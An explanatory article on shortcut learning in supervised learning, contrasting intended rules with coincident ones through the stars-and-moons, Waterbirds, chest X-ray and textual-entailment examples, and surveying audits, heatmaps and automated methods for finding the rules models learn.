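# Telling the intended rule from a coincident rule in supervised learning

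## What training examples can and cannot show

In supervised learning, people collect inputs such as photographs or sentences, label each with the correct answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. The model then labels inputs that nobody has labelled. The trained model is in effect a rule that gives an answer for every possible input, but the examples fix that rule only at the inputs they contain. Many rules can agree on all of those inputs and disagree elsewhere. Usually the people who built the training set wanted one particular rule, and a high score on fresh examples is weaker evidence than it seems that the model learned it.

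### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a very small example of the problem. Its dataset has 2,000 images of stars and 2,000 of moons, each with a single white shape on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Every star is at a random spot in the top right or bottom left quarter, and every moon is in the top left or bottom right. The stars are also bigger than the moons. So three properties of an image predict its label: the shape's outline, the number of white pixels, and the pair of quarters in which the shape sits.

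They trained a fully connected network on these images. In this kind of network, every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so each pixel position has its own weights. The network labelled all the training images correctly and did very well on new images made the same way. The researchers then tested it on 2,000 more images in which a star or a moon could appear anywhere on the canvas, and accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance.

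That figure is close to what a rule based on location alone would score. About half of randomly placed stars land in the quarters of the image where stars usually appear, and a location rule classifies only those images correctly. Until someone moved the shapes, a location rule and a shape rule would have had the same scores.

The same researchers also trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image and, in their version, averages the results over all positions. It scored 100% on both the training images and the images with random positions. The moved stars were still bigger than the moved moons, so a network that counted white pixels would also have scored 100%, and the result doesn't show whether this network learned shape or size. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a test set with random sizes would rule out pixel counting, but they report no such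 test.

The *intended rule* is the mapping from inputs to answers that the people who built the training set want the model to learn. In the example, the intended rule is to label by shape. A *coincident rule* is a different rule that gives the same answers on all, or nearly all, training examples, such as labelling by location or by white-pixel count. A *divergence case* is an input on which two candidate rules give different answers, such as a star in the top left corner (for shape and location) or an unusually small star (for shape and pixel count).

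The *divergence rate*, d, is the share of inputs from a given source that are divergence cases for a given pair of rules. For shape and location, d is zero among images made by the training recipe and about one half among images with random positions. A training set is *ambiguous* for a pair of rules if it contains no divergence cases for that pair.

A *same-source test set* consists of held-out examples from the same distribution as the training set. Textbooks call it an "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) test set, and in practice people get one by splitting their data at random before training. Coincidences in the training data then also appear in the test data, which is why the location rule passed.

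A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended rule. Location and size are both spurious here. A *shortcut* is a coincident rule that a trained model uses and that fails when conditions change. Location was therefore a coincident rule for both networks but a shortcut only for the fully connected one. Older names for this problem include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The two networks learned different rules from the same images because they have different *inductive biases*. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one rule rather than another when both fit the data.

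*Worst-group accuracy* exposes shortcuts by measuring a model's accuracy on the group of test images where it does worst. The images are grouped by label and spurious feature (stars in star quarters, stars in moon quarters, moons in star quarters, and moons in moon quarters). On images with random positions, a rule based only on location would have an average accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

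*Inoculation prompting* applies to language models, which take instructions as part of their input. It means training with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, in the hope that the model ties the trait to the instruction and drops it when the instruction is removed. In the stars-and-moons example, the equivalent would be a caption on each training image that asks for an answer by location. Some papers instead use "inoculation" to mean adding divergence cases to a training set.

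### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules for a task into four sets, each inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, most of them useless. An example is "answer 'star' whenever the image has a white pixel", which fails because every image has some.
2. Rules that fit the training data. This set still includes rules that overfit, such as a lookup table that stores the 4,000 training images with their labels and guesses on everything else.
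3. Rules that also pass a same-source test. The lookup table drops out, while shape, white-pixel count and location all stay in.
4. The intended rule, which goes on giving the wanted answers when the test data differ systematically from the training data.

Training finds a rule that fits the training examples, and the held-out test checks that the rule also works on new examples of the same kind. Ordinary practice does not check whether it is the intended rule. Nor can anyone compare the model with the intended rule directly, since for most interesting tasks nobody can write that rule down. If they could, as Geirhos and colleagues observe, they would hardly need to estimate it from examples. But people can usually give the right answer for a particular input, which makes divergence cases, where the intended and coincident rules give different answers, so valuable. For example, a person who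 cannot define a star well enough to program it can still recognize one in the top left corner of an image.

### How rare disagreement hides

Stars and moons is an extreme case because the recipe excludes all cases where the rules disagree. More often the rules disagree occasionally, and the question is how many examples a training set needs before it is likely to include a disagreement.

Let f be the intended rule, g a coincident one, and d their divergence rate on the source that supplies the training data. If the examples are independent draws, each of them misses the divergence cases with probability 1 − d, so the chance that n examples contain no divergence case at all is

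(1 − d)^n.

Suppose the rules disagree on one input in a thousand, so that d = 0.001. Then a training set of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance of being ambiguous, and a training set of 5,000 has about a 0.7% chance. For small d the expression is close to e^(−nd), so only the product of n and d matters. If a rival rule disagrees with f on one input in 100,000, a training set of 100,000 examples also has about a 37% chance of being ambiguous. A 95% chance of at least one divergence case requires roughly 3/d examples, or 3,000 when d = 0.001.

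When d is zero, the chance of ambiguity is 1 for every n, so more data from the same recipe will never help. Something close to this also happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcut opportunities remain even when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude, because very large and varied datasets still contain systematic biases.

Strictly speaking, a single divergence case among 5,000 training examples is enough to exclude g, but it does not exclude the rule "g, except on this one image". A large network can memorise individual examples, so it could learn this patched version of g, which behaves almost exactly like g on fresh inputs.

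Testing on held-out data from the same source is little better at telling the two rules apart. Suppose a model has learned the coincident rule g exactly, and the test labels follow the intended rule f. The model errs only where the rules disagree, so its error rate is d, the fraction of such cases. If d = 0.001, the model scores 99.9%, and few people would investigate the remaining 0.1%.

Real labels also contain mistakes. If a task has two possible answers and the labellers get 1% of the labels wrong at random, a model that has learned f perfectly will have a measured error of 1%, and a model that has learned g will have one of 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.98, or about 1.1%. (The factor 0.98 enters because a wrong label occasionally matches g's wrong answer.) On a test set of 10,000, this is about 100 errors against 110, and such a count varies by about ten either way by chance. Someone who had both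 rules could compare them input by input and would soon see where they differ. Usually, though, the evaluator has only one trained model and one score, with no copy of f for comparison.

Learning theory, the part of machine learning that proves when a model will do well on new data, offers nothing stronger, as the derivation of its simplest guarantee shows. The guarantee assumes a finite list of H candidate rules, one of which produced the labels without mistakes. A rule that errs on a share ε of inputs fits all n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, the same expression as before. Summed over the list, the chance that any rule with an error of ε or more fits every example is at most H(1 − ε)^n. With a million rules and 5,000 examples, that bound falls to 5% when ε is about 0.34%. So with 95% confidence, every rule that fits the data is right on more than 99.6% of inputs from the same source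 as the examples.

This guarantee is valuable, but f and g both satisfy it. It excludes rules with a large divergence rate from f, but not those with a small one. It also doesn't cover other sources, where d for the same pair of rules may be much larger. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly describes results of this kind as showing that, for small classes of rules, test error is close to training error.

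*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline *underspecified* when many distinct models would perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The paper argues that if the pipeline selects models only by that performance, it returns an arbitrary one of them, and choices that don't affect the score can greatly affect how the model behaves under new conditions. "Arbitrary" here must mean that the score does not determine which model is returned, since the stars-and-moons networks did not learn their rules at random. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, a score on the training distribution cannot be used to choose among models for a different distribution.

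### Counting the rules that remain

In a small enough case, we can count the rules that fit a set of examples. Suppose each stars-and-moons image has three features with two values each (star or moon outline, large or small, and one diagonal pair of quarters or the other), which gives 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A rule gives one of two answers to each input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each labelled example with a new combination of features halves the number of rules that still fit. After four distinct inputs 16 rules remain, after six there are 4, and all eight need labels before only one remains.

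In terms of shape, size and location, the experiment's 4,000 training images contain just two distinct inputs, the large star in the star quarters and the small moon in the moon quarters, and 64 of the 256 rules fit them. Images with random positions add two more combinations and reduce the number of rules that fit to 16. Those 16 include the shape rule, the size rule and a majority vote of the three features, but not the location rule.

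For any input that still lacks a label, exactly half of the surviving rules give "star" and half give "moon", because each surviving rule can be paired with another that fits the examples equally well and differs from it only on that input. The split is even whether 64 rules remain or 2. Any preference for one label on an unseen input must therefore come from something other than the data.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through the same count with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, and a rule determines which bowls are tasty. After an algorithm has seen six of the eight kinds of bowl, four rules still fit the data. Whatever it predicts for the last two kinds, it is right about both under one rule, right about one under two rules, and wrong about both under the fourth. Its average error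 across the four rules is therefore one half, the same as that of an algorithm that always predicts the opposite of the pattern in the data.

Philosophers encountered this problem before machine learning researchers did. In 1955, Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and first examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald found to be green so far is also grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the two conflict about the first emerald that anyone examines after t. The records up to t are an ambiguous training set, and every divergence case lies in the future. Goodman argued that people rightly project "green" because they have used that word, and not "grue", in so many past predictions.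 He called this entrenchment, which is a fact about the people who classify emeralds. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, generalises the oatmeal count. It shows that every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly one half on inputs outside its training set, averaged uniformly over all possible truths.

The theorem supports a modest conclusion, that any procedure leading from data alone to a rule must have an inductive bias. Wolpert's formulas also point to this conclusion. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) traces how well an algorithm generalises to how well it is "aligned" with the real world, meaning with the truths that are in fact likely given the training set. Some readers have drawn the stronger conclusion that no learning method is better than any other, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject, rightly it seems. The theorem's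 uniform average gives a world in which labels follow no pattern as much weight as any other, and nobody has given a reason to weight worlds that way. In their view, doing so amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible.

People commonly defend a bias by pointing to earlier problems on which it worked, but this is itself an inference from past cases to new ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* concludes that a theory of why learning works has to argue for its particular bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask for less. They note that many standard methods take both the data and a class of candidate rules that a person has chosen for the task. Theory can then show that the method does as well as possible relative to that class, and the choice of class needs its own local defence. For someone who wants the intended rule, this is useful mostly as a reminder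 to examine the choice of class, because the proof does not distinguish f from g if both are in it.

Learners favor some rules over others even when the training examples fit both, and researchers can measure these preferences. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account of the stars-and-moons experiment, three of the researchers write that shape and location are both valid solutions under the training setup, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer one. That is true of the images alone but too strong for an actual network, as their own convolutional result suggests. The convolutional design makes location hard to use, so anyone who knew the design could have predicted that the network would not rely on it.

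### Waterbirds, a near-coincidence

Most datasets used to study shortcuts contain a few divergence cases. The best known of these datasets is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background and about 5% on the other. The mismatched 5% are the divergence cases, where classifying by the bird (the intended rule) gives a different label from classifying by the background (the coincident rule).

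Sagawa and colleagues give a total of 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. The full counts appear in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023):

| Bird | Background | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 642 |

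The divergence cases are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, 240 images in all, so d is 5.0% in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds in the test set, which raises d to 50% and provides enough rare cases to measure accuracy on each group. In the training set, 98.4% of images with a land background show a landbird, but only 85.2% of images with a water background show a waterbird, because there are many more landbirds than waterbirds.

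A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of images in the training proportions, but on none of the waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way. After one pass through the data, its average test accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, quite close to the background rule's results. After 300 passes, the network labelled every training image correctly, including all 240 divergence cases. Average test accuracy rose to 97.3%, but worst-group accuracy was still only 60.0%.

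Since the test set is balanced and the training set is not, Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their share of the training set, so the 97.3% average estimates accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data. Even an average this high can hide frequent errors in a small group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a model could fail on 40% of them and lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

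This training set contains 240 examples that contradict the background rule, so by the earlier arithmetic it is far from ambiguous. The network fitted all of them and still did badly on new examples of the same kind. It may have learned to use the bird only in part, or it may have memorised many of the exceptions and kept the background rule for everything else, like the patched g above. The scores are consistent with both explanations. So including some divergence cases in the training data does not guarantee that the model learns the rule they support.

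*AIM* (2025), a paper on a method for making image classifiers easier to interpret, describes two commonly used versions of the dataset, one with 95% of the training birds on the matching background and one with 100%. In the 100% version, both rules fit every training example, so only an assumption from outside the data can favour the bird over its background. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports that methods designed for complete correlation underperform when the training set contains a few exceptions to learn from.

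### Whose rule, and when it matters

The Waterbirds images do not determine whether a model should classify by the bird or the background. An ecologist who wanted to sort photographs by habitat could use the same files and rename the labels "water" and "land". The background would then be the intended feature and the bird the spurious one. The 240 exceptions would count as wrong labels, and the 100% version would have no wrong labels. Geirhos and colleagues say that which rule is intended is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations about it. The intended rule depends on what some people want from a model, so no analysis of a training set can identify it without information about the set's purpose.

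It also follows that the harm from a coincident rule depends on its divergence rate in use, which can differ from the rate in training. Where the rate in use stays near zero, g is as good as f, so a coincident rule is not a defect in itself. For example, if stars only ever appeared in the top right and bottom left, a model that sorted by location would always give the wanted answer.

Whether an error rate counts as "near zero" depends on the number of uses and how much harm an error does. A rate of one in a thousand means a thousand wrong answers in a million uses, which may be tolerable in a photo album but not in a hospital. Errors may also be concentrated among certain users. For someone who mostly photographs ducks in woodland, nearly every picture is a divergence case, whatever the rate over all users. A low rate among ordinary inputs also offers little protection against someone who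 gains from a wrong answer and can choose the inputs, since that person will look for the exceptions.

Estimating the rate in use requires a sample of the inputs the model will receive, and someone must also have thought of g. Geirhos and colleagues could measure the effect of location because they had made location predict the label, but in most training sets nobody has listed the other features that happen to predict it.

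## Listing the rules the model might have learned

To test whether a model uses a rival rule, someone usually has to think of the rule first. The investigation of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers, shows one way to look for such a rule. In 1904 a thirteen-person commission investigated Hans and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then removed one possible cue at a time. He kept spectators away, had strangers ask the questions, fitted the horse with blinders, and used questioners who did not know the answers. Hans could still answer strangers, but he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and only 2 of 35 when he could not. In 1907 Pfungst demonstrated that the horse was watching people's posture. Questioners tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed,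 with a slight jerk of the head, at the last one.

The rules "do the sum" and "stop when the questioner relaxes" predict different behavior when the questioner does not know the answer. Critics note that Pfungst never managed the reverse experiment, giving the cue at a wrong number to see whether Hans stopped there. That would have tested the cue more specifically than blinders did, since blinders also hide everything else about the questioner.

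### Auditing how the data came together

The history of a dataset often suggests rival rules before anyone trains a model. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, for testing. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

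They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861 on the same pooled test. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images come from NIH. For a rule that gives only two scores, AUC is the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. A network can also identify the hospital from the images. The one Zech and colleagues trained to do this misclassified only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

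The pneumonia network scored 0.815 in Indiana, no worse than its 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone or its 0.733 on NIH images alone. The fall from the pooled score of 0.931 therefore need not mean that the network failed to transfer. The pooled score was high because most of the comparisons used to calculate it were between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. The Indiana score is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

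Zech and colleagues got better evidence by varying the coincidence. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
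| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, scores rose at the familiar hospitals and fell in Indiana. The Indiana intervals overlap, but all four unbalanced sets led to lower scores there than the balanced one.

An audit that checked only which hospital each X-ray came from would have missed a coincidence between department and disease. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues found out how the network could tell them apart only after looking through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours and distinctive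 text.

Early COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme version of the problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) assembled a dataset the same way others had for several published models. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from NIH. "Has COVID-19" and "comes from the web collection" therefore had a divergence rate of zero.

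Networks trained on this data did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. It remained when they used simpler models, and when they tested the networks counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Networks they trained on the Valencia images, where both classes came from one region, also did well on images from their own sources and poorly on the others.

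Software can do part of the audit. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one named property of an image, and checks whether their output separates positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast each separated the cases in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. AutoQC, the tool in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, computes statistics for a large collection and selects images for people to review before training. These tools help most with properties that someone has already thought to measure. Manual audits depend on records and on people who know how the images were made.

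### Training on part of the input

Another way to find coincidences is to withhold something that the intended rule needs. In textual entailment, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The intended rule needs both sentences. A *hypothesis-only baseline* is a classifier trained and tested on the hypotheses alone. With three equally common labels, guessing scores 33%, so a clearly higher score means that the hypotheses contain clues to their own labels.

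Even one clue can raise the score. In a balanced sample of MNLI, a large entailment dataset, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that 32% of the contradictions had a negation word such as "never" or "not" in the hypothesis. Of all the pairs with such a word, 53% were contradictions. Given these figures, a rule that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis has a negation word, and otherwise always gives the more common of the other two labels, would score at least 39% without reading a premise. A trained baseline can combine many such clues.

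Ranking X-rays by hospital alone is the same sort of baseline, with the whole image withheld. Researchers can also keep only a part of the image that should be uninformative, such as the border. Zech and colleagues examined their hospital-recognising network on 100 NIH images and found that, on average, 73% of the regions in a 7-by-7 grid were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out one conspicuous marker would therefore not have hidden the hospital.

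This method works only if the input has a part that should not be enough by itself to determine the answer. It also misses rules that need the whole input. For example, one coincident rule for entailment is to answer "implies" when the two sentences share many words, but a hypothesis-only classifier cannot use this rule because it is not given the premise. A high score is evidence about the dataset, and a model trained on full inputs may not have learned the same rule. Srikanth and Rudinger's 2022 paper on this point, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite, is titled *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

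### Heatmaps, and the stories they invite

A heatmap, or saliency map, is made from the trained model and colours each pixel of an image by its influence on the model's output. DeGrave and colleagues used a version that gradually blends a reference image into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. Their maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm.

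Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and it is easy to pick out the striking ones. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for grouping heatmaps. According to *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026), the method clusters them across a dataset to find strategies that recur within a class. For instance, if a classifier reads text printed on some of its photographs, the heatmaps for those photographs should form a group, and a person can inspect a few members of each group instead of every image.

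A common objection is that people can interpret a heatmap to fit almost any explanation, and I think this is right when the heatmap is the only evidence. A map shows where the model is sensitive, but not which property of that place matters, so highlighted lungs could mean that the model uses signs of disease or merely the exposure of the film. A property of the whole image, such as sharpness, has no single location for a map to highlight. A map is also evidence only about the network it came from. Zech and colleagues' maps highlighted metal left-right tokens, but those maps came from a network that had learned to identify hospitals, so they do not show that the pneumonia network used the tokens.

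One way to test whether a model learned a suspected rule is to derive a prediction from that rule and check it. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that their model relied on the left-right markers, so they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, an increase that multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose.

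They then trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and back, to find differences the heatmaps might have missed. This network changed the markers and the borders, but also the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The training images therefore contained both coincident and real signs of the disease, and an explanation based on only one kind would have been incomplete.

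### Letting software propose the rules

Bolaños and colleagues automate the step from heatmap to description for audio classifiers. Their software silences short pieces of a clip to find which ones affect the classifier's output, and keeps the most influential tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts. A concept is kept if it emerges from at least three of the six sets of descriptions.

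To have known answers to check against, they planted five correlations by choosing training clips in which the target sound occurred with a particular companion. They then tested each classifier on target clips with and without the companion. Recall here is the average of the classifier's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips.

| Target | Planted companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Companion in the pipeline's output |
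|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

Recall fell significantly for every target except the dog, so the classifiers had learned four of the five shortcuts. The pipeline clearly named three of those four. "Continuous Sound" is a weak description of wind, although someone who listened to the clips could probably identify it. One of the six audio-language models led to "Wind", but the agreement requirement, meant to remove errors, also removed this correct answer.

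Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they score only whether the expected concept is on the list and do not penalise extra ones. The list for the applause classifier trained without laughter also includes "Explosion" and "Beep", which an auditor who did not know the answer would have to check too.

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava separate the claim that a feature predicts the label in the training data from the claim that a trained model relies on that feature. Their procedure tests the first claim with statistics and the second by intervention.

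A language model first reads training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. Each proposal is a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, so anyone can run it on the whole dataset. The model made 625 proposals for MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code, kept the patterns that correlated with a label in one part of the sample and again in another, and selected ten.

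They then tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained on MNLI. They first looked at divergence cases already in the dataset, which are pairs where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it usually goes with. Both models gave the pattern's usual label too often on these pairs, for all ten patterns. That could have other causes, so they next used GPT-4o to make minimal edits that removed a pattern without changing the correct answer. They confirmed with the code that the pattern was gone and used a different language model to check that the answer still held. They counted a model as relying on a pattern if removing it lowered the probability of the pattern's usual label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

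BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing the overlap between sentences that shared more than two words had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "implies" by 15 points. Removing a negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. Three patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Both models had trained on the same dataset, so no statistic of that dataset could have predicted this difference.

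Ravuru and Srivastava give more weight to the one pattern for which neither model passed the test: "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction are ten times higher with this pattern than without it, the strongest correlation among the ten patterns. But their results also show an average fall of 7.4 points for it, more than for two patterns for which BERT passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect reliance on it. The three patterns for which only one model passed are better evidence for the distinction they draw.

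On film reviews, none of the 13 testable patterns passed. All were lists of words such as "excellent" or "worst", which predict the label because they express the opinion it records. The results for online comments, labelled toxic or non-toxic, are harder to interpret. The procedure picked out names of religious and ethnic groups, which are plausible spurious features, but the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, and removing one may change the correct label. Software can propose a rule and measure its effect, but a person still has to decide whether it is part of the intended one.

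The procedure also misses patterns that a simple line of code can't express, such as topic or style. Its edits can change more than their target. When several patterns occur together, the software removes them all, so the measured fall is an upper limit for each one. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

### From suspicion to candidate

A suspected rule is worth testing once someone can apply it to a new input without consulting the model. For example, people can apply "score the image higher if its corner contains a Mount Sinai token" to any image, then look for images on which it and the intended rule disagree. "The model looks at the corner" is too vague, because nobody can use it to score an image. The rule should also match the training labels better than chance, which people can check by counting how often they agree.

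It also helps to have some sign that the model responds to the cue. The model might make more errors on existing examples where the cue and label conflict, or its output might shift more after a small edit to the cue than after an irrelevant edit of the same size. Where mistakes would be serious, a rule may be worth testing even without such a sign, which may be missing only because nobody has tried the right edit.

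The list below gives rules that Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network might have learned from its NIH and Mount Sinai training images, with the failures inferred from each rule. The intended rule is to score an image by signs of pneumonia in the lungs. Most of the predicted failures have not been tested.

| Candidate rule: score higher if... | How it could arise | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
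| the image looks like one from Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate of 34.2% there, 1.2% at NIH | At a new hospital, scores depend partly on how closely its images resemble Mount Sinai's |
| the corner has a Mount Sinai token | Technicians place tokens in ways particular to each hospital | Pasting the token onto an NIH image raises its score |
| a portable scanner took the image | Staff use portable scanners for patients too unstable to move | Missed pneumonia in outpatients, false alarms for bedside patients with clear lungs |
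| the image has the ward scanner's colours and text | Pneumonia is more common on the wards than in the emergency department | Missed cases in the emergency department, and changed scores when a ward replaces its scanner |
| the patient looks old | Average age of 63 at Mount Sinai, 47 at NIH | Missed pneumonia in young adults |
| a radiologist would mention pneumonia as a possibility | Mount Sinai's labels count such mentions as positive | Too many alarms when judged against confirmed diagnoses |

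The experiment with the five patient sets gives the first rule the most support. The age rule is only a guess from the patient statistics. The list includes only rules that people have noticed, but training several models to disagree with one another can reveal candidates that nobody has described.

Testing at a new hospital would not detect all of these rules. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at unfamiliar hospitals, so a rule based on either could still work there. A rule based on portable scanners may also still work, since other hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed too. Testing that rule would require bedside images of patients with clear lungs, and images of pneumonia in patients who walked to the scanner.

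## Which rule a network trained from scratch tends to pick

An audit can find many rules that fit the training labels, but a network rarely uses all of them equally. To measure which it relies on most, researchers build a training set in which several features predict the label equally well, train a network from random weights, and test it on inputs where the features disagree. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network may have used the hospital because it predicted the label so well, but when every feature predicts the label perfectly, the statistics of the data can't explain a preference for one of them.

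### Colour first, orientation last

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues call their version of this experiment WCST-ML, after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which checks whether a person can switch from one sorting rule to another. In a small example, the images form a grid with three colours as rows and three shapes as columns, each numbered 1 to 3. The training set contains only the diagonal cells, where the colour and shape have the same number, and that number is the label. Every cell off the diagonal is a divergence case.

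After training, the researchers score the network on the whole grid once for each feature, counting that feature's number as correct. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape, because the shape number matches the colour number in a third of the cells. The same scoring works with more than two features.

The experiments used two datasets. DSprites contains simple shapes on a black background, and the features were colour, scale, shape and orientation. UTKFace contains 33,488 photographs of faces with labels for age, gender and ethnicity. A fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, were trained on each dataset. The experiments were repeated from ten random starts.

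On DSprites, all three architectures scored near 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3% for everything else, so they used colour alone. ResNet20 also picked up scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On the faces, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no feature dominated. None of these three features could account for the networks' perfect scores on new diagonal images, which suggests that the networks also used something nobody had labelled. When the researchers left out colour, scale took its place, and when they left out ethnicity, gender did.

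The order in which networks prefer features seems to depend partly on the architecture, and not only on the features themselves, as Scimeca and colleagues conclude. In the stars-and-moons experiment, a fully connected network used location and a convolutional one did not. WCST-ML varied position at random, so it could not have revealed this difference.

### How much room each rule takes up

Their explanation starts from all possible settings of a network's weights. Many settings fit the diagonal images. Some of these implement the colour rule on the whole grid, and others implement the shape rule. If far more settings implement the colour rule than the shape rule, training is more likely to end at a colour-rule setting.

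Nobody can count the weight settings directly, so Scimeca and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. For each feature, they trained ResNet20 on the full grid with that feature as the label, which produced networks that used it. They shifted these networks' weights by varying amounts and retrained them on diagonal images. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after a large shift, while those that had used other features gradually moved to colour as the shifts grew. They also traced paths between pairs of networks along which every weight setting fits the diagonal images. On the path from colour to orientation, the networks used colour until close to the end.

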